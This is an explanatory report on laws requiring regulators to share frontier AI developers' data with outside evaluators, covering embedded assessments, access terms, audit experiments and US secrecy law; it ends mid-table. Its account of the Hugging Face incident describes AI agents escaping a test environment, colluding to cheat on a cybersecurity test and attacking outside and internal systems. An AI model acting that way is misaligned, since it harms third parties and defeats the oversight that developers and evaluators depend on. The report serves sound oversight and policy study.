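# Laws that make regulators share company data with outside evaluators, and their use for frontier AI

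## The three steps from company to regulator to evaluator

Regulators know a great deal about companies that other outsiders don't. Drug makers send them trial data, chemical firms send them formulas, and banks let them inspect loan books. Regulators generally may not pass this information on, but some statutes make exceptions, and a few require them to give it to outsiders who will check it. For example, US law requires the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, to supply billing data to organisations that measure how well doctors and hospitals perform.

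Legislators could write the same kind of rule for AI. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of the evidence about how safe those models are. (Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count.) Outsiders usually need the developer's permission to check that evidence. Companies resist giving it for reasons of commercial confidentiality and privacy, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

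An evaluator is a person or body outside both the company and the regulator that tests a product, checks a company's claims or studies its conduct. Evaluators can include university researchers, non-profit laboratories and consulting firms. When an evaluator gets company information through a regulator, the information moves in three steps: the company reports to the regulator, the regulator shares with the evaluator, and the evaluator or the regulator informs the public. The law can separately forbid, permit or require each step. For example, a statute might require a company to report every accident in full but forbid the regulator to disclose any of them.

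The company's report limits what can reach the evaluator, because a regulator cannot share information it never received. In the summer of 2026, autonomous software agents built by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues read its definition as covering little beyond death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. On that reading, the break-in triggered no mandatory report, so even the strictest sharing rule would have had no filing under that law to share. Developers also lack some information themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes what developers know about how they built a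 model from what happens when people use it. Information about use sits with the organisations that deploy the model, and often nobody collects it.

The next step is onward sharing, in which the regulator passes company information to someone else. This is usually forbidden, and three terms come up constantly in explanations of why. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's recipe for mixing its training data could qualify. Confidential business information is a wider class that covers anything a company submits and claims would harm its competitive position if disclosed, which might include a planned release date or the price it pays for computing power. Someone must then decide whether the claim is right. A public-records exemption allows or requires an agency to withhold a document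 from people who request it under freedom-of-information law. Anyone can make such a request, including a competitor. The exemption doesn't necessarily mean the agency must also refuse a vetted evaluator who has signed a confidentiality contract, and a statute can treat the two cases differently.

Even when the earlier steps succeed, an evaluator may be unable to publish what it learned without the company's permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the non-profit evaluator METR received a wide range of non-public information from several companies and wrote a private report for each. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose before it wrote the public version. OpenAI likewise had the right to redact non-public information from the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face break-in, according to Goyal and colleagues.

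### "May" and "shall"

Most of the difference between a weak sharing law and a strong one can come down to one verb. Here are two invented clauses:

> (a) The Agency **may** give a qualified evaluator any risk assessment that a developer has filed under this Act.
>
> (b) The Agency **shall** give a qualified evaluator any risk assessment that a developer has filed under this Act.

Both clauses lift a ban. Without either, general secrecy rules would apply and the evaluator would probably get nothing. Clause (a) gives the agency a power to share, which it can decline to use. If an evaluator asks for a risk assessment and the developer's lawyers object, an official who grants the request risks a lawsuit and a less cooperative company at the next filing. Refusing carries very little risk. There is therefore reason to expect that agencies will leave many such powers unused, though how often they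 do is an empirical question.

Clause (b) creates a duty to share. Once the evaluator meets the stated conditions, the agency must share, and an evaluator it turns away can point to a breach of the law. Disputes then shift to the exceptions and to the conditions, such as who counts as "qualified", whether an appendix is part of the "risk assessment", and how long the agency can take. Whether a law creates a real duty therefore depends on its exceptions as much as on the word "shall". For example, clause (b) would give the agency discretion again if it added "unless the Agency considers that sharing would harm the developer's competitive position".

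### Four arrangements, and a way round the regulator

In the simplest arrangement, the regulator hands over data it already holds, as with Medicare. According to the Federal Register's *Medicare Program Availability of Medicare Data for Performance Measurement* (2011), the Affordable Care Act of 2010 added a provision, effective on 1 January 2012, that requires standardised extracts of claims data to go to "qualified entities", which use them to evaluate the performance of providers and suppliers. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, essentially defines a claim as an itemised bill for services to a patient. Doctors and hospitals already had to send those bills to get paid, so the sharing rule requires nothing more of them and gives them no obvious opportunity to refuse. The drawback is that the agency gathered the data for its own purposes, so a billing record shows that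 a surgeon operated, but much less about whether the operation was a good idea.

Alternatively, the regulator can order the company to open its data to a researcher the regulator has approved. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data, as *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes. With this approach, the regulator need not hold the data, which is useful when the material is too large or too sensitive to file with a government office. The researcher might work in a secure environment, a controlled room or computer system where people can analyse data but not freely copy it.

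A regulator can also appoint the evaluator as its agent. If the statute lets the regulator demand documents or inspect a system, the evaluator may be able to do so on its behalf. The secrecy duties usually apply to the evaluator too. The evaluator answers to the regulator, which may decide what to do with the findings, including whether to share them. When the regulator's own staff do this work, it is ordinary supervision. One commenter quoted by NTIA proposed such supervision as a model for AI, citing the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city.

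The last of the four arrangements is publication. The regulator releases the information to everyone, or makes the company do so, and nobody has to decide who is qualified to read it. This works only for material that can safely be public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the standard developer's argument that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Even a reader who doubts some of these claims can accept that some facts should be shared with a few careful evaluators but not with the public. The other three arrangements exist for such facts.

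All four run through the regulator. A law could instead require the company to admit evaluators directly. Much of the current discussion of frontier AI is about this option, usually in the form of an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer's premises or systems for a sustained period. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as deep access to a developer's infrastructure, staff and documents, on terms that both sides settle before the review begins so that the developer cannot narrow them partway through. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks every frontier developer to embed evaluators who keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.

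So far companies give outside evaluators direct access voluntarily. OpenAI announced a first group of embedded assessors in November 2026. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it said they would receive source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved copies of models and conversations with the engineers responsible, as each evaluation required. The best argument for direct access is that a regulator's files don't include conversations with engineers. But a company can narrow what it has volunteered, which is the best argument for a legal rule. Safety researchers complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier. OpenAI replied that no standards for such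 evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the balance of power will shift only when the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend, by November 2026, whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies that develop the most powerful systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

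The law can require companies to give evaluators access directly and also require regulators to share company data with them. An evaluator inside one company can learn much more about it than any filing would show, but can't see the other companies. A regulator that receives filings from all of them can share the data an evaluator needs to compare them.

### Records and model access

What a regulator of frontier AI could share, if the law told it to, depends on what the law makes developers file. The table lists the likely candidates. All of them are records, meaning documents and data about models. They don't include model access, which is the ability to query a model or inspect its internals.

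| Record a regulator might hold | What an evaluator could check with it | What would still take model access |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: the developer's rules for when a model is too dangerous to release and which safeguards it then needs | Whether the company followed its own rules, if other records show what it did | Whether the safeguards stop a determined user |
| Unredacted risk assessment: the full reasoning about a particular model, including passages missing from the public version | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and what the redactions hid | Whether the evidence survives new tests |
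| Incident reports | Whether similar failures recur across companies | Whether a fix works |
| Test results, with the methods behind them | Whether the tests could have found the danger | Whether someone else gets the same results |
| Compute records: how much computing power a training run used | Whether a model crosses a legal threshold | What the model can do |

Evaluators with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of what happens inside the model, and white-box access lets them see all of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to resources other than the model, which include most of the records in the table. How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. NTIA observed that a researcher may need only inputs and outputs to find out whether an application discriminates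 unlawfully, while commenters told the agency that judging the damage from malicious use of advanced AI may require far more access.

An obvious weakness of records is that the company wrote them. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers (simple models that sort inputs into categories) and simulated a developer who sometimes reported a model's real response to a query and sometimes substituted its response to a different input. An automated auditor had to tell the honest reports from the manipulated ones, with varying amounts of data, computing power and access to the model's inner layers. Access to the model was decisive. The result comes from toy models, and a real developer who faked test results would face legal risks that a simulation does not include. Still, it gives some support to the common-sense view that an evaluator who has only the paperwork is poorly placed to detect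 that it is false. The experiment did not measure how far documents and logs can replace access, though Goyal and colleagues mention both as possible extensions of their method. That trade-off, the most important one for a duty to share, therefore remains unknown.

Model access alone also leaves gaps, because a person who can query a model for a week learns nothing about which warnings the company's staff raised or how many earlier versions failed. For its risk report, METR therefore asked for both the participating companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about how those companies used and monitored AI. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

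A regulator may also lack access to the model itself. Earlier in 2026, before the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without obtaining access, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its own models unprompted. A law that requires a regulator to share its files doesn't help an evaluator who needs the model, unless it also secures model access for the regulator or the evaluator.

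### Who evaluates frontier AI now

A few non-profits and specialist companies, together with government science institutes, do most of the outside evaluation. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names OpenAI's embedded assessors as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic works with METR, the consulting firm Accenture, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. Most of the government institutes count as evaluators because they have no regulatory powers. A speaker on Lawfare counted ten such bodies, of which only the EU's AI Office was also a regulator. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements with developers, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

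Nearly all outside evaluators depend on the developer's consent. METR marks each entry in its list of model evaluations as a partnership or as having had no company involvement. Of fifteen entries between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve were partnerships, and the other three concerned models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Evaluators usually have no such access to closed models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators therefore tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

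## What evaluators of frontier AI need and what contracts give them

An evaluator that hopes to be invited back will probably accept less access than it would like. The harm depends on how much this weakens its findings. For example, if extra queries could make up for missing access to a model's internals, developers could keep those internals private with little harm to anyone else.

### Three simulated audits

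Goyal and colleagues designed their experiments to look for this kind of substitution. In each one, a small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor. The researchers score the probe against known answers, then vary its model access, data and compute and score it again. At the lowest level of model access, the probe sees only the model's final output. Higher levels add the raw numerical scores behind that output, then the hidden layers (the model's intermediate calculations), starting with those closest to the output. Data is the number of queries the auditor can make or, in one task, the number of transcripts it receives. Compute is the size of the probe, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

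If *r* is a combination of the three resources, *P(r)* is the best score that any probe design achieves with it. Combinations with the same *P(r)* form a level curve. If an auditor does as well with 50 queries plus the hidden layers as with 500 queries and the output alone, both combinations lie on the same curve, and a developer could offer either. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit. *P(r)* is a lower bound on the best possible score, since a better method might score higher with the same resources.

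| Audit task | Models | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Queries and compute |
| Detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Access |
| Detect lies by a language model | 4 downloadable language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access, nearly all of it from one hidden layer |

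The first task is to estimate the fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approved 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap would be 0.10. A larger probe cut the average error in the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is about what one would expect, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs plenty of them.

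Outputs are much less useful to an auditor when the developer fakes them. In the manipulation task, the simulated developer replaced the model's real response with its response to the most similar input that flipped the answer at about the same level of confidence. The researchers scored the auditor with AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest from manipulated responses. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries it made. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised this by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. With all three, the auditor averaged roughly 0.7 across large and tiny query budgets, still far from reliable detection. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model.

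The lie-detection task used transcripts of real language models from a public benchmark, in which a user asks whether a statement is true and the model either answers honestly or lies because its instructions tell it to. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the auditor's AUROC by about 0.17 when it had no access to hidden layers, and by about 0.06 when it had access to some. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the auditor scored 0.90, just below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A developer who refused to open the hidden layers could therefore have nearly made up for it by sharing thirty times as many transcripts. With one hidden layer and all 3,000 transcripts, the auditor scored 0.98. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

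How well more transcripts made up for less access differed between models, however. An auditor who saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, and more transcripts could fully replace access to the hidden layers only for Mistral's. A rule that sets the level of access based on tests of one model could easily set the wrong level for the next.

The probes performed much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, two of the probes did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts usually made performance on unfamiliar kinds of lie slightly worse, plausibly because the probes fitted the quirks of the lies in the training set. The poor performance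 on unfamiliar lies may be the most important result for frontier AI, where evaluators often look for misbehaviour that nobody has seen before and so have no labelled examples to train probes on.

These are small experiments. The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five numbers as input, and the published contour maps show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which probably inflates the scores. No task resembles checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether a company followed its own safety rules. Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and compute together for each purpose, instead of access alone. That advice is sensible even if none of the trade-offs measured here holds for a frontier model.

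### Weakened data and missing records

A company that agrees to share data can still alter it first. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and one that predicts healthcare coverage. The auditor estimated how differently each model treated different groups, using aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Even in this task, one of the simplest an auditor can have, common ways of trimming and anonymising individual records strongly increased the auditor's error rates and made its assessments unreliable.

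A company could instead share synthetic data, meaning artificial records that copy the statistical patterns of real ones. Zaccour and colleagues warn that synthetic data can introduce spurious patterns and remove outliers, who are more likely to belong to minorities and so are often the people a fairness audit is about. Privacy protection distorts aggregate statistics less. A company can add a little random noise to a table of a model's correct and incorrect predictions and barely change the result, because no single person affects the totals much. But if the company calculates the totals, the auditor still has to trust the company.

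Poor data also makes it easier for a company to dismiss unwelcome findings. After the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, the tool's developer and some academics dismissed ProPublica's statistics. Zaccour and colleagues think limited access causes many such disputes. They also point out that a company can release low-quality data and claim credit for transparency.

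The privacy problem applies to frontier AI mainly where the data include users' conversations. A risk assessment or a log of automated tests contains little information about private individuals, so the usual reason to alter it is commercial. Altering it could still do similar damage, because an evaluator who gets only a summary of test results cannot check that summary.

Evaluators of frontier AI also ask for many things that are neither queries nor statistics. Zaccour and colleagues cite a typology by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which counts methodology, documentation and internal evaluations as outside-the-box access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wrote in October 2026 that testers of unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and the company's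 simulation tools, as an employee studying similar questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that, for serious incidents, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. These requests are based on experience rather than controlled experiments, and the best-documented case so far is METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

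### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out that investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, but they found a way to communicate, cooperated to cheat on the test, and attacked Hugging Face in the process. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let the investigators study what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

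The agreement covered seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded several questions that an outsider might care about more: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies would help. It also excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

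The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, for a total of six days, and the extra visits greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They noted in their draft that the set was incomplete. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board, bringing the total to around 1,300. To see what was still missing, the team tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they now had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, though most transcripts still lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

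Some findings changed during the investigation. For example, the investigators thought a recurring name in the messages referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it referred to an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had not invited them back, the public report would presumably have contained that mistake. A regulator with the transcripts and a duty to share them would have made the investigators less dependent on invitations, but they would still have needed OpenAI's staff to explain the data. The investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

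OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either, so the restriction on querying it was apparently not aimed at outsiders. Still, the restriction meant the investigators couldn't put the model back in similar situations to see what it would do. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

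Many of the transcripts OpenAI supplied ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), too much for three people to read. The investigators handed most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as much less reliable than human researchers. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was among those under investigation. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of the model, which the investigators valued at around $400,000, and had raised its usage cap tenfold by the third visit.

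OpenAI could redact parts of the published report, but not the general scope and terms of the work. For intellectual property reasons, it limited the public report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The private report contained more than 100, so the public one paraphrases some of the others. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report. The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to other feedback from OpenAI.

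In a footnote, the investigators explain that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell from the published text which passages would have been different. The footnote is still better evidence than a general suspicion that evaluators soften their criticism in return for access, because the investigators volunteered it about their own work. They also praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

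### Who controls the report

The following month, both leading American developers promised outside evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October 2026 that both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the private negotiations. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

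Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports until it had established a working relationship with them. New firms usually have less bargaining power, and under this policy they also have less freedom to publish criticism, though it is understandable that a company would trust an old partner more. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

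Earlier arrangements with OpenAI had been stricter. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the public post. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, although they expected more transparency in future.

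The evaluators' open letter on minimum conditions had more than 200 signatories by October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Besides editorial control, they ask for broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation, according to Reuters. Protection from retaliation addresses the problem in METR's footnote, since an evaluator that fears losing access may censor itself even if its contract gives it full editorial control. A contract can forbid a developer to cut a review short over a bad finding, but it is harder to see how one could oblige the developer to hire the same evaluator again.

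Developers have serious reasons for wanting some control. An embedded evaluator sees information that would be very valuable to a rival, and several evaluators work for more than one developer. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols for its November assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Few organisations do this work, and a ban on serving two developers at once would make the pool smaller still, though refusing to let evaluators in at all would be worse.

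Outside access also raises security concerns. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary query access to infer some of a model's characteristics, extract training data or train a competing model on its answers. Evaluators can also cause accidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. Some such tests lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so an evaluator's mistake can matter as much as a developer's.

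These reasons justify withholding particular facts and regulating where evaluators work, but they don't obviously justify control over an evaluator's conclusions. Withholding facts can be hard to separate from controlling conclusions. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk. In the Hugging Face report, for example, the agents' verbatim reasoning was among the best evidence of why they attacked, but OpenAI rationed it. Contracts tend to resolve this conflict in the developer's favour. One that Reuters saw could bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, as is usual when technology companies hire outside firms.

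### The November terms

OpenAI negotiated agreements with its four embedded assessors. The most detailed published terms are those of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. The table compares Apollo's terms with those of OpenAI's earlier arrangements.

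| Work at OpenAI in 2026 | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Queries to the model, with its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Review of the monitoring system, July to August (CNA) | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Broad public summary; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation, July to August (METR) | Agents' messages and transcripts, and nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information; the report says whether important redactions remain unexplained |
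| Apollo Research's pilot, from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo's terms are clearly better than METR's in June. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can therefore block publication of some evidence but can't hide that it has done so. That is useful to readers, though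 they won't know what is missing.

An assessor's access remains much narrower than an employee's. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones, and it selects the staff Apollo may interview. Assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, NPR reported. An employee with a serious worry might well keep quiet as a result. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not selected. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read what employees tell one another on the company's Slack.

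The other agreements vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour. According to thezvi, Transluce cannot publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a significant gap because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report primarily to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

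Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that in the week he left the company he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. The four assessments are pilots that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a longer one with broader access in early 2027. But thezvi points out that none of the four covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Much of the evidence on that question would be in documents, which an evaluator could read without access to a model.

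## Why regulators must keep company information secret, and how a statute changes that

Suppose a US federal agency has documents showing whether a frontier developer follows its own safety commitments, and an outside evaluator asks to read them. An official who shares them without legal authority could go to prison. The developer could also sue to stop the disclosure, and if the government had promised secrecy, it might owe the developer compensation. A well-drafted statute can remove the criminal risk and greatly reduce the other two.

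### The Trade Secrets Act

The criminal penalty comes from section 1905 of title 18 of the US Code, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trade Secrets Act*. A federal officer or employee who discloses protected business information "to any extent not authorized by law" faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their job.

The Act protects much more than trade secrets. It covers information that "concerns or relates to" a firm's processes, operations or style of work, as well as its profits, losses and confidential statistics. A developer's account of how it tests its models would probably qualify. According to *Protection Of Government Property*, part of an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, a conviction requires proof that the official knew that policy, regulation or law forbade the disclosure. Officials are therefore unlikely to go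 to prison for an honest mistake, though few would want to take that risk.

The Act also restricts disclosures that an agency makes openly and deliberately. The Supreme Court established this in Chrysler v. Brown (1979). As a government contractor, Chrysler had to file reports on its workforce and affirmative action programmes. In May 1975, the Defense Logistics Agency told the company that third parties had requested documents about its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware. The agency decided to release them, relying partly on a Labor Department regulation that allowed such disclosures when they served the public interest. Chrysler sued on the day the documents were due to be released.

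The government argued that the Act was essentially aimed at leaks and did not bind the heads of agencies, but the Court unanimously disagreed. It then asked whether the Labor Department's regulation was the kind of "law" that can authorise disclosure. To qualify, a regulation must affect people's rights and obligations, rest on a power that Congress granted, and go through the required procedure, usually public notice and a chance to comment. The regulation affected rights, but the department had skipped notice and comment, and the Court could not find a suitable grant of power.

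The missing grant of power matters most for AI. Several statutes arguably allowed the government to collect Chrysler's reports, but the Court refused to treat a power to collect information as a power to disclose it. It also held that a general "housekeeping" statute, which lets department heads manage their own records, did not authorize disclosure. So if Congress only required developers to file risk assessments, the agency that received them would probably have no authority to share the confidential parts. Congress doesn't have to spell out every disclosure, because the Court required only that a judge could reasonably conclude that the grant of power covers the agency's disclosure regulation. But an agency that relied on vague wording would risk a lawsuit, so a clause ordering it to share is much safer.

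Companies can enforce the Trade Secrets Act without a prosecutor. The Supreme Court held that Chrysler could not sue under the Act itself, but could ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Such suits can cause long delays even if the company eventually loses. Four years after the requests for Chrysler's documents, the Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the Trade Secrets Act covered the documents.

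The Act applies to federal officials and a few other groups, such as private-sector employees on assignment to an agency. It generally wouldn't cover an independent evaluator who lawfully received a developer's files, so a sharing statute would need to bind evaluators in some other way. Congress could, for example, require a data use agreement, a contract that sets what a recipient may do with shared data and the penalties for breach. The Act doesn't cover state officials either, so a state legislature would have to deal with its own state's secrecy laws.

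### Why the public-records exemption does not settle the matter

An evaluator could instead file a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The request would probably fail because of Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person.

The Supreme Court broadened the exemption in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked for data on how much individual shops received through food stamps, the federal programme that helps poor people buy groceries. Shops don't usually reveal these figures, and the government had long promised to keep them private, according to Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). For 45 years, lower courts had applied the exemption only if disclosure would cause substantial competitive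 harm, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Supreme Court Shakes Up FOIA Exemption for Confidential Information* (2019). The justices dropped that requirement by a 6–3 vote, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* reports that several later courts have held that it isn't. Justice Department guidance took the same position.

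A developer might give an agency a log of failed safety tests whose release would embarrass the developer but teach its rivals nothing. Under the old standard, the agency would have struggled to justify withholding the log. Now the developer may only need to show that the log is commercial information and that it keeps such logs private. Frontier developers keep most of their internal documents private, so public-records requests are likely to produce very little.

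Exemption 4 does not require the agency to keep the log from evaluators. In Chrysler, the Court held that the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions only permit an agency to withhold documents. The bar on sharing comes from the Trade Secrets Act. An agency also can't use the Freedom of Information Act as its authority to release exempt documents, because they lie outside that law.

A sharing statute can therefore leave Exemption 4 unchanged and provide only the authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires. Drafters would be wise to add a sentence confirming that the agency can still refuse public-records requests for the same log, since a competitor might argue that the log is no longer confidential once an evaluator has read it.

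### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

The Fifth Amendment limits what Congress can do by statute, because it forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on confidential filings is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell a pesticide, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data. In 1978, Congress allowed the EPA to use one company's data when assessing another's application, and to disclose health, safety and environmental data to "qualified requesters" even if the data contained trade secrets. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, sued.

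The Court held that a trade secret is property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats it as property. It then asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning roughly whether the company had good reason to count on secrecy when it developed and submitted the data. The answer depended on when Monsanto submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided at the time | Would using or disclosing it be a taking? |
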